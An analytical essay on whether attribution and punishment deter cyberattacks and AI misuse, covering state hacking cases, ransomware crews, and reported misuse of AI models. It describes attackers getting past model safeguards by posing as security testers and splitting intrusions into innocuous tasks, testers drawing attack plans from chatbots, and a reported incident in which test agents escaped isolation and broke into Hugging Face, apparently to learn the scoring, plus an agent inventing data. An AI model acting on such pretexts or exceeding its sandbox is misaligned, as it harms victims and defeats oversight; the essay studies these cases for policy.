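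Even capture may not lead to punishment. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers who had travelled to the Netherlands to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog. The Netherlands expelled them because they carried diplomatic passports, and the United States probably did not have charges ready in time to request their extradition. American prosecutors announced charges that October.

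Hinck and Maurer conclude that criminal charges do not seem to penalize states enough to make them stop. FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) reports that John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it began the policy, agrees that prosecution cannot solve the problem alone and said that relying on it to do so "was never the strategy".

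Charging or naming attackers does them some harm. Boyusec, a Chinese company whose employees the United States charged with stealing trade secrets, shut down within about a month. After Western governments named the Russian officers who had targeted the chemical weapons watchdog, the investigative group Bellingcat used the names to search vehicle registration records and found a list of 305 apparent members of the same agency. But exposure can provoke a government as well as restrain it. When the watchdog investigated the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain, Russia responded by trying to hack it.

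This evidence consists of case histories that end in 2019, with no comparison group. States that already attack often are the most likely to be blamed, so their continued attacks don't show that blame had no effect. American prosecutors have kept bringing charges, and in March 2025 they charged twelve Chinese citizens, including two police officials and employees of a private hacking contractor.

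### North Korea after WannaCry and Russia after NotPetya

In May 2017, a worm called WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding money to unlock them. It disrupted hospitals across Britain. In June, NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not have recovered their files by paying. Both attacks were among the most damaging on record, causing billions of dollars in damage, and the United States blamed a government for each.

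| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | May 2017 | June 2017 |
| United States publicly blames a state | North Korea, December 2017 | Russia, February 2018 |
| American sanctions | September 2018 | March 2018 |
| American charges | One programmer, September 2018 | Six military intelligence officers, October 2020 |

North Korea denied that Park Jin Hyok, the accused programmer, existed. A month after the charges, the FBI warned American companies that North Korea would keep attacking financial institutions, and it did. In 2021, prosecutors charged Park and two other North Koreans with plotting to steal more than $1.3 billion. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

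North Korea had little left to lose from new sanctions because it already faced severe ones. Sanctions may even have made theft more attractive, since they cut off lawful ways of earning foreign money. No North Korean worm on the scale of WannaCry has followed, but the threat of punishment may have had little to do with that. A government that wanted money had good reason to give up worms, since WannaCry's ransom payments came to only about $140,000 and the Bybit theft brought in roughly ten thousand times as much.

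Russia was slower to face charges. Hinck and Maurer were puzzled that none had followed NotPetya by the time they wrote, and suggested that American officials might be protecting their intelligence sources. The charges came in October 2020 and also covered attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics.

The same military intelligence agency continued its attacks. In February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, Russia disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by attacking the American company Viasat. That April, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to use malware to cut off electricity. In December 2025, attackers used destructive software against wind and solar farms and a heat-and-power plant in Poland, but electricity and heat supplies continued. The Polish government blamed Russia.

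None of these attacks spread as widely as NotPetya. Russia may have learned that a worm that escapes its target brings sanctions and unwanted attention, or that such a worm is a poor weapon, since NotPetya also infected companies in Russia. Sanctions on a handful of officers and agencies were a light punishment for damage on that scale, and other governments that noticed may have been more reassured than frightened.

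### The fall in Chinese commercial hacking

The best evidence that public blame can change a government's behaviour comes from China. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing American companies' secrets for years. The United States charged five of the army's officers in May 2014. In April 2015, President Obama authorised sanctions on computer attackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that he was considering sanctions against Chinese companies. On 25 September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

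FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that the firm believed were working from China or for its interests. The number of networks they compromised fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that American intelligence officials quietly agreed that commercial hacking had fallen.

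The agreement cannot explain the whole fall, because almost half of it had happened by July 2015, two months before Obama and Xi met. FireEye concluded that the causes had begun more than a year before the agreement.

FireEye found only 262 compromises in more than three years, too few for 70 new ones a month. Its monthly counts seem to include every network that intruders were still inside, so an intrusion lasting ten months would be counted ten times. If so, new break-ins probably began to fall earlier than the counts suggest. The counts could also have fallen partly because victims removed intruders faster. FireEye could see only its own customers and cases, and some groups changed their methods after being exposed, which may have made them harder to detect.

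The case for deterrence relies on what the United States did before the agreement. Its charges against serving officers were unprecedented, and Hinck and Maurer cite reports that Chinese officials took the arrest of Su Bin in Canada a month later even more seriously. The threat of sanctions also seems to have had an immediate effect. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* reports that just before Xi's visit to Washington, China arrested some hackers on a list the American government had supplied.

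FireEye gives at least as much weight to changes inside China as to US actions. Xi was bringing scattered military hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own profit. If fewer soldiers were stealing secrets on the side, intrusions would have fallen whatever the United States did.

Goldsmith, a law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, combined the two explanations. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016), he suggests that Xi learned through American exposure about hacking that he had not authorised and wanted to stop. Carlin had similarly said that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what others were doing. On this view, the accusations worked more by informing Xi than by frightening him. Informing a leader would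 not deter a government whose leader had ordered the attack, as a leader presumably would for an attack on a foreign power grid.

Attacks also moved elsewhere. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* reports that economic espionage became rare in the West but did not decline in Asia. Still, 13 groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

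The improvement did not last. By late 2017, researchers were reporting more thefts of trade secrets, and some thought the work had passed from China's army to its Ministry of State Security. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two people linked to that ministry with a twelve-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Twelve allied countries issued statements condemning China, and the United States accused it of breaking the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Old Threat* reported that the thefts had resumed. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the American government judged that Chinese cyber espionage had returned to its pre-agreement level.

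The relapse came during a trade war. By late 2018, China already faced tariffs on a large share of its exports, so it had less to gain by holding back. The two governments may also never have agreed on a rule. Segal (2022) testified in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* that they still disagreed about whether industrial espionage by computer is legitimate.

Recent evidence gives no sign of renewed restraint. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes continuing Chinese economic espionage through hacking, insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. The security firm CrowdStrike reported a 150% rise in Chinese cyber espionage in a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Combating Cyber-Espionage Requires Enterprises to Keep Their Eyes on the Endgame*. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the increase may partly reflect better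 detection. In 2025, China's hackers also used an AI agent to run most of one espionage campaign.

China's case still suggests that accusations can reduce attacks for a year or two if the accuser asks for something specific and makes a credible threat to a trading partner with a lot to lose. Those conditions did not hold for North Korea, and hardly held for Russia. Even with China the effect was temporary, and a delay does little to prevent a single catastrophic attack.

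### Ransomware crews in safe havens

Ransomware crews, who lock victims' files and demand payment, fall between ordinary criminals and state hackers. They often work from countries that will not hand them over. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, police cooperation with adversary states is typically impossible, and cumbersome even with allies. Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker* estimated that fewer than 1% of reported computer crimes in the United States led to an arrest. By comparison, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016.

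A state that harbors a criminal may have its own reasons to protect him. The United States charged the Russian Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running a network of hijacked computers that stole bank details. It later emerged that the network had also been collecting information of interest to Russian intelligence. Bogachev has never stood trial in an American court, but the FBI and its partners disrupted his operation by dismantling the network when they announced the charges.

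A haven protects criminal crews only while they stay there. American agents detained Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers, while he was on holiday in the Maldives, and a court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Russia tries to reduce this risk for its citizens. It imposed sanctions on American officials involved in Seleznev's case and has pressured other countries that were considering extraditing Russian hackers.

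A state that shelters attackers can also start to act against them. In May 2021, a Russian-speaking crew called DarkSide attacked the company that runs Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. DarkSide said it wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society, and within about a week it announced it was closing. President Biden pressed President Putin to act against such crews, and in January 2022 Russian police arrested alleged members of another crew, REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts convicted eight of those arrested, but released four of them in 2025 because they had already spent long enough in custody.

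DarkSide's retreat looks like deterrence. The group wanted a ransom but had accidentally become a national security problem, and its members seem to have feared what the American government, or their own, might do. An extortionist using an AI agent might also retreat if his attack caused more damage than he intended, but only after the damage was done.

Pressure on another crew had the opposite effect. In December 2023, the FBI seized websites belonging to ALPHV, which had forbidden its partners to attack hospitals. ALPHV responded by lifting the ban. Two months later, one partner attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, and patients across the country had trouble getting prescriptions. ALPHV had kept the ban while it thought restraint might protect the crew, and dropped it once the FBI acted anyway. Trager and Zagorcheva's point about sparing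 groups that hold back seems to apply to criminals too.

### Why no state has caused a catastrophe by computer

No government is known to have killed thousands of people with a computer attack. This may be because governments fear retaliation, and some evidence supports that explanation. Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 but has not caused one in the United States, which could do Russia far more harm in return.

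But Russia also had much more reason to attack Ukraine. It had been fighting there since 2014, and by 2022 it was openly at war and had little further retaliation to fear from Ukraine. Even so, it did most of its damage to the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones. It made few attempts to cut power through cyberattacks, and the blackouts they caused were short. This suggests that restraint elsewhere may be partly due to the difficulty of such attacks and the availability of better weapons to governments willing to fight a war.

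Governments may also be saving their attacks for a war. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, and had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies believed that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. China has not carried out such sabotage, which fits deterrence quite well. It also fits a plan to wait for a war, because a blackout in peacetime would warn the United States and give up access that took years to obtain.

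The absence of a catastrophic computer attack is weak evidence that threats of retaliation deter states. Suppose that, without such threats, states would carry out one catastrophic attack every 30 years on average. The chance of seeing none in 20 years would be about 51% (exp(−20/30)). If threats halved the rate of attacks, the chance would be 72%, only 1.4 times as high. Even if threats prevented every attack, the chance would be only about twice as high. These rates are invented, but no realistic rate would make such a short record decisive.

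Governments also hide much of the evidence that might show whether fear of being identified deters attacks. A state that considers an attack and decides against it rarely announces its reasons, and a private warning that worked may stay secret for decades. Researchers would need to compare periods when states feared being identified with periods when they did not, but no government has ever given up the threat of retaliation to make that comparison possible.

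The reason states have held back matters more as AI improves. If they have feared retaliation, that fear should keep restraining them as long as victims can still work out who attacked them. If the attacks have been too difficult, agents that make sabotage easier would remove that obstacle, and governments would already depend on their threats of retaliation by the time they found out whether those threats work.

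## Reported misuse of AI and what happened to the people behind it

Spies, criminals and killers have already used AI models, and the companies that run the models have caught some of them. None of this misuse was catastrophic, but it is the closest evidence available on whether operators fear being traced. The useful questions about each case are how far anyone traced the operator, whether the operator seemed to care about being traced, whether they were punished, and whether the misuse stopped.

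| Case | How far anyone traced the operator | Did the operator seem to care? | Did punishment follow? | Did the misuse stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign (2025) | To a Chinese state-sponsored group, with no person named in public | Only enough to lie to the model | No known charge or sanction | On the banned accounts |
| Data theft and extortion with Claude Code (2025) | To accounts, with no person named in public | Unclear | No known charge | On the banned accounts |
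| Suspected administrator of child-abuse websites (2025) | To a named man | Hid his location but talked about using ChatGPT | Criminal charge | Presumably, for him |
| Tumbler Ridge killings (2026) | To an account, eight months before the attack | No, and she opened a second account | She died at the scene | No |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots | To interviewed militants, after the fact | Apparently not | None reported for using AI | No |

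### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign on its own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and used its own program to divide each intrusion into small tasks for separate agents, so that each task looked legitimate by itself.

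People did 10 to 20% of the work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

Anthropic was able to link the agents' sessions to accounts, though not quickly. The agents sent thousands of requests, several a second at peak, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). It named no individual, and it published a detailed description of the attack without its evidence for blaming China. A government that wanted to retaliate would have needed that evidence or its own.

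To avoid being stopped, the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. But they ran the campaign through an American company that could read everything their agents did, which suggests that they weren't very afraid of being identified. They may have expected Anthropic not to notice. They may also have expected little to happen if it did, which would have been reasonable, since states that other governments had blamed for attacks had faced few consequences.

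Anthropic told the authorities and notified affected organisations. Two senators, Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst, called for a coordinated federal effort against the new threat, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. No government appears to have publicly charged or sanctioned anyone over the campaign. That could still change, since American prosecutors took more than three years to charge the Russian officers behind NotPetya.

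Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it could not undo the intrusions that had succeeded. Anthropic found signs that the operators had already handed access to the breached systems to other teams, who would no longer have needed the agents. Anthropic also could not see whether the group switched to another company's model. Switching would not have been especially hard, because the campaign relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and the operators' own software mainly connected those tools to the model.

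Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had worked on a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, and that the user later asked for help with a status report indicating that it had gone ahead anyway. The user was probably not worried about being traced, since he gave evidence of the campaign to the company that had refused to help him. The ban seems to have been the only penalty.

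In a later report, from September 2026, Anthropic used 37 labels for other groups or campaigns. Some of these could be earlier operators who returned and were given a new label.

### Criminals whose AI records reached the police

In August 2025, Anthropic reported the closest real case to the extortionist in the earlier examples. A criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, but prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone. If he lives where he could be arrested, either the identity link failed or the police are still investigating.

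AI records contributed to a US criminal case that became public in October 2025. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, had been chatting online with the suspected administrator of child-abuse websites on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. The suspect mentioned that he used ChatGPT and described a couple of harmless things he had asked it to write. The agency obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over records of whoever had entered those requests.

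Investigators had distinctive text that must have passed through one account, and they asked OpenAI which account it was. This resembles the canary method that Chocron and colleagues propose, except that the suspect supplied the text himself. Investigators did not need OpenAI's records to identify him, because he had also let slip details of his family, his health checks and his connection to an American military base in Germany. Prosecutors charged a man with conspiring to advertise child-abuse material.

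He had taken some trouble to hide his location but talked freely about a service that kept records under his account. Early investigations probably benefit from this kind of carelessness. As more suspects learn from court papers that police can search AI accounts, the careful ones will stop talking about them, and some will stop using them for crime. The second change would be deterrence or displacement, but both changes would leave police with less evidence.

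Police in Seoul, South Korea, arrested a young woman after two men died in motels, and first accused her of causing death by injury. In February 2026, they changed the accusation to murder because they found on her phone that she had asked ChatGPT whether the mixture of drugs and alcohol she allegedly used could be fatal. Her questions were evidence of what she knew, which is often hard to prove. A record of conversations with an AI model can therefore lead to a more severe punishment even when it doesn't make the person more likely to be caught.

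Investigators can still reach a suspected accomplice when an attacker dies. In May 2025, a man died while blowing up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Investigators found that he had used an AI chat program in his research. In June they arrested a second man, whom they accused of sending him chemicals for the bomb. The second man had flown to Poland a few days after the attack, and Poland sent him back. He died in custody before trial. The police seem to have found him mainly by tracing parcels and travel, and to have used the AI records only as supporting evidence.

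In each of these prosecutions, the police had a body, a bomb site or a suspect who had talked before they looked at anyone's AI account. An agent that cuts off a region's electricity from another continent may leave no such evidence, and investigators would then have to start with the account records.

### The Tumbler Ridge killings

On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, where police found her dead of an apparently self-inflicted gunshot wound.

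According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), OpenAI identified a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter in June 2025 while looking for abuse of its service, and banned it for breaking the usage policy. The company considered telling the police but decided not to, because it did not see an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, or planning for it. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the killings.

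OpenAI disclosed later in February that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. It said its system for recognising returning users had missed the account, which it found only after police made her name public.

Two things went wrong here. Nothing deterred her, and nobody interrupted her preparations.

The case is weaker evidence about deterrence than it seems. She knew from the ban that the company had noticed her, and she opened another account anyway. But a ban is a weak threat, because a determined user can replace an account in minutes, and the police did not know what the company had noticed. Even so, a stronger threat would probably have failed, since she attacked a school in a small town where people knew her and, like many such attackers, did not survive to face trial.

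Interdiction needed much less. Somebody had to see the danger, connect it to a person and tell somebody able to act. OpenAI saw something worrying and had eight months to report it. The four links between an attack and a punishment don't include reporting, on the assumption that a vendor with alarming records will pass them on. If a vendor's rules keep its logs inside the company, even perfect logs may not stop an attack.

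It is uncertain whether a report from OpenAI would have saved anyone. Police already knew about the attacker. They had visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report might have persuaded them to take the guns away again, or they might not have acted on it.

OpenAI defended its caution by saying that reporting too readily can distress young people and their families, for example if officers arrive unannounced. A 2025 case in Florida shows that the problem is real. A school's monitoring software alerted the police to a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. He said he was joking about a friend who had annoyed him, but the police arrested him.

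The size of the problem depends on how many harmless people a rule catches. Suppose a vendor flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports them all, the police make 2,000 inquiries for every future attacker. A stricter rule might report 100 accounts and catch two of the five. The police would make only 50 inquiries per attacker, but they would not hear about the other three. These numbers are invented, and vendors don't publish the real ones. Without the real numbers, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the threshold in June 2025 was unreasonable, or reasonable with a bad outcome.

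OpenAI has since changed its rules. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February 2026, it said that its reviewers could now refer a case even when the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and it promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account it banned in June under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. OpenAI sets these rules itself, so it can change them again, and other vendors may set a different threshold.

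If people learn that a chatbot's owner will call the police, some of those thinking about violence will stop mentioning it or will switch to a model on their own computer. A few may give up the idea, but an attacker who doesn't care about punishment could still attack, and the vendor would lose the warning. A vendor that wants to deter attacks should advertise its reporting, while one that mostly wants to interrupt attackers who don't care about punishment might do better to say little about it. A company can pursue both aims to some degree, though OpenAI's new rules became public because of a scandal, not because the company had decided which aim mattered more.

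### Terrorists who use chatbots

The Tumbler Ridge attacker had no known ties to any movement. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has studied people with extremist motives. In October 2026, its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reported at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analysed twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. The researchers focused on whether AI helped to prepare attacks and excluded propaganda, where its use is already widespread.

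In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he may have used AI in his planning. They have disclosed few details, so it isn't clear whether a vendor's records led to the arrest or investigators found the conversations afterwards. The police stopped him before an attack, and nothing suggests that fear of being traced had deterred him.

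In two earlier attacks, the use of a chatbot came to light too late to help. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and an attack by a 16-year-old at a Finnish school that May. The Las Vegas attacker, who killed himself at the scene, had asked ChatGPT how to evade law enforcement. He evidently cared about being caught before the attack, even though no court could punish him after it. A visible chance of being stopped may deter such a person even if the threat of prison doesn't. The Finnish attacker spent months refining a manifesto with a chatbot, and people who write manifestos usually want others to know who they are.

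Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, seem even less worried. Cambridge University researchers interviewed militants, who said of AI that they "use it a lot". ICCT reports that jihadist groups train their regional affiliates to use AI and give them guidelines on its use. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, former members also told the researchers that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI remains conventional.

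A vendor might well be able to tell which accounts such a group uses and roughly where its members are. But the Nigerian state has been trying to arrest or kill these men for years, so being identified as chatbot users adds almost nothing to the danger they already accept. Losing their accounts would matter only if replacements were hard to get. The interviews are also biased, because a militant who talks to researchers has usually left the group or been captured, and he may exaggerate what his old comrades could do.

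People refused by one AI model can easily switch to another. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with online platforms, in which about a third of 27 AI models gave helpful answers to terrorism-related requests. At that rate, a user who tries three models at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that helps.

### An undercover test of whether companies notice

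The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested the four most used AI services in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released that November, describes how its staff posed as customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks. The companies did not know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so they probably reacted as they would have to real customers.

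Each of the four services refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. But only one company suspended an investigator, and only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the conversations, and GAO could not determine whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. GAO's summary of the companies' responses does not mention any report to the police. A company could have made a report that the summary left out, but police would then have had reason to contact the customer, which was GAO.

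Each test took less than 12 hours, so a suspension afterwards would have been too late to interrupt the planning. It could still have exposed a plotter who needed weeks to gather materials, if the company had told someone. The tests involved four conversations with models that the companies have since replaced, so they can't show how often the companies catch real plotters. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that paid American accounts like the investigators' have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Giving those accounts less scrutiny is sensible, but an attacker could exploit this by stealing or renting one.

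The responses the investigators received matter more for deterrence. They spent hours seeking help with attacks and got a mixture of answers and refusals. FedScoop reports that one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third drew refusals, a third harmless answers and a third redirections to something safer. Ordinary users also get refusals to innocent questions, and none of the reported reactions would have told a real plotter that a person had noticed him. The Danish men in the DNA study, by contrast, knew from the swab that the police would recognise them. Senator Hassan, who requested the test, now wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. If Congress requires that, plotters will learn of it from the news, even if the companies tell them nothing.

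### Checking identities before granting access

Vendors can also withhold the most dangerous abilities from anyone they haven't identified. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets customers verify their identity to use its models for sensitive security work. Companies can apply on behalf of their teams, and a smaller group can ask for more permissive models by invitation. Everyone else gets a version that refuses or restricts more of this work.

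The main effect of this on a would-be attacker is denial, although it also collects names, as tracing does. He doesn't get the capability, so his attack is less likely to succeed, even if he lives in a safe haven or doesn't mind dying.

In an invented example, the man in the safe haven whose expected penalty was about $10,000 could gain $300,000 from a successful attack or earn $70,000 from honest work in the same time. An unrestricted model gives him a 50% chance of success, so the attack is worth $150,000 less the penalty, and he attacks. He still attacks if perfect tracing raises his penalty to $20,000. If the identity check instead leaves him with a restricted model that gives him a 20% chance, the attack is worth only $60,000 before the penalty, and he chooses honest work. The check deters him when tracing doesn't because it works without anyone having to arrest him.

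The check also lets the vendor, rather than the model, judge whether users are who they claim to be. GTG-1002's operators got help partly by telling Claude that they were security testers, and a model that receives only text has no good way to verify such a claim. A vendor can ask for a passport, a company registration and a client who will confirm the work.

Checking identities only for risky uses, such as searching a network for weaknesses, also burdens fewer people than a general rule like South Korea's, which made nearly every commenter on large websites prove who they were. Most of an AI vendor's customers never need to search a network for weaknesses, and those who do are often professionals used to background checks.

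A verified customer faces ordinary deterrence because the vendor knows whom to report. The threat of being reported is quite strong against a security engineer with a career to lose, but weak against a customer who used somebody else's passport.

Attackers can get around the scheme by looking legitimate. A thief can take over a verified account, or an employee of a verified firm can misuse his own. A government has a better option, because it can use real security companies. Boyusec, whose employees the United States charged with stealing trade secrets, was a registered Chinese company, and a contractor like that could pass many checks without lying. Vendors could refuse every applicant from a rival country, but they would also be refusing its defenders. Rejected applicants can still download open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the vendors' models. The scheme therefore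 gives defenders a head start of only those few months, and less when the attacker is a state.

### When the operator blames the agent

Some correctly traced attackers will dispute what the trace means. An operator could admit that the agent was his but deny telling it to attack anyone. Before 2026 that would have sounded like a poor excuse, but events have since made it believable.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.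 Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) points out that, in the same year, criminals and other attackers deliberately used AI agents to breach government agencies and steal passwords. A victim that finds an agent in its network now has to consider both that someone directed the attack and that the agent acted without being told to.

Suppose a government traces an agent that broke into its systems to a foreign ministry. If it thinks only 2% of such break-ins happen without an order, it is 98% sure that the ministry meant to attack. If incidents like the one at Hugging Face raise its estimate to 30%, it is only 70% sure. If it wants to be 75% sure of guilt before retaliating, it would now hold back, even though the trace was perfect. The excuse that the agent acted without an order would be even more useful in a criminal trial, where prosecutors usually have to prove intent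 beyond reasonable doubt.

Other evidence can restore some of the victim's confidence. If the agent went straight for a substation that the ministry had reason to want disabled, and such a choice is five times as likely with an order as without one, the victim's confidence rises again to about 92%. An agent that strayed during a test would more likely have hit something connected with the test, as OpenAI's agents did.

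The best evidence is usually the operator's instructions. When a model is hosted, the vendor's logs contain what the operator requested and approved. GTG-1002's operators approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the theft of data, so anyone with those logs could reject the claim that the agents had acted alone. OpenAI's explanation was believable largely because outside investigators could examine its records, and a victim can ask any operator who gives the same explanation to allow a similar examination. An innocent company has every reason to agree, but a ministry would say that its records are secret, and might say so even if it were innocent.

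An operator who planned to blame the agent would have to run it on his own computers, give it a vague goal, and avoid approving its steps. He would then have less control over the attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its work. A state that wanted a precise effect on a power grid would take a large risk by leaving the details to an unsupervised agent. The risk matters less to an attacker who would be satisfied with any damage, and it will shrink as agents become more reliable.

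Governments could punish operators for their agents' attacks whatever the operators intended, as the law often does with people who keep dangerous animals. Claiming that an attack was unintended would then be no defense. Shavell's argument for punishing dangerous acts before they do harm also supports this, since running a capable hacking agent without containing it is dangerous regardless of its purpose. But an honest company that expects to be punished as an attacker has less reason to admit that an agent was its own, and the victim may then spend weeks suspecting a foreign state. Litwak describes the same problem with stolen uranium. Hugging Face learned within days whose agents had attacked it, partly because OpenAI came forward. A lighter penalty for operators who promptly report their own incidents would preserve the incentive to come forward, but a deliberate attacker could also use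 it to reduce its punishment.

### The people who never appear in the reports

All of this evidence comes from people who went ahead. Someone who considered using an agent for an attack but gave up because the vendor keeps logs leaves no trace in an account, a court file or a news report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, but the count doesn't show how many others would have tried if they had been less afraid of getting caught.

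Even the trend in such counts can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a vendor's model in one year and the vendor catches 10% of them, or 100 people. The vendor then improves its monitoring and publicizes the change. Half of the 1,000 stop, and the vendor catches 30% of the remaining 500, or 150 people. The published count has risen by half even though misuse has fallen by half. The count would also rise from 100 to 150 if monitoring stayed the same and misuse rose by half.

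The cases also tend to involve careless operators. An operator who used a stolen account for a few hours, or ran a model on his own computer, is much less likely to appear in a vendor's report than one who sent thousands of requests through the same accounts. The apparent indifference of GTG-1002 might therefore be typical only of the operators whom vendors catch. On the other hand, vendors choose which cases to publish and have reason to prefer those in which they look vigilant. The ICCT's twelve plots are also a selective sample, because researchers can include only plots that the police discovered or somebody carried out, and in which someone then found the use of AI.

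A vendor could learn more about deterrence from a randomized trial than from any of these reports. It could tell a random half of its new customers, when they open an account, that it keeps logs, can link them to a name and reports planned violence to the police. It could then compare how often its monitoring flagged accounts in each half. Monitoring would have to treat both halves identically, or a difference in detection could be mistaken for deterrence, a problem that Anker and colleagues solved in Denmark with their three-week limit. Fewer flagged accounts might still mean that people had moved to another model rather than given up. Since almost nobody attempts catastrophic misuse, the trial would mostly measure fraud and petty hacking. It would still be the first direct measurement of whether being identifiable changes what operators do, and a large vendor could run it in a few months.
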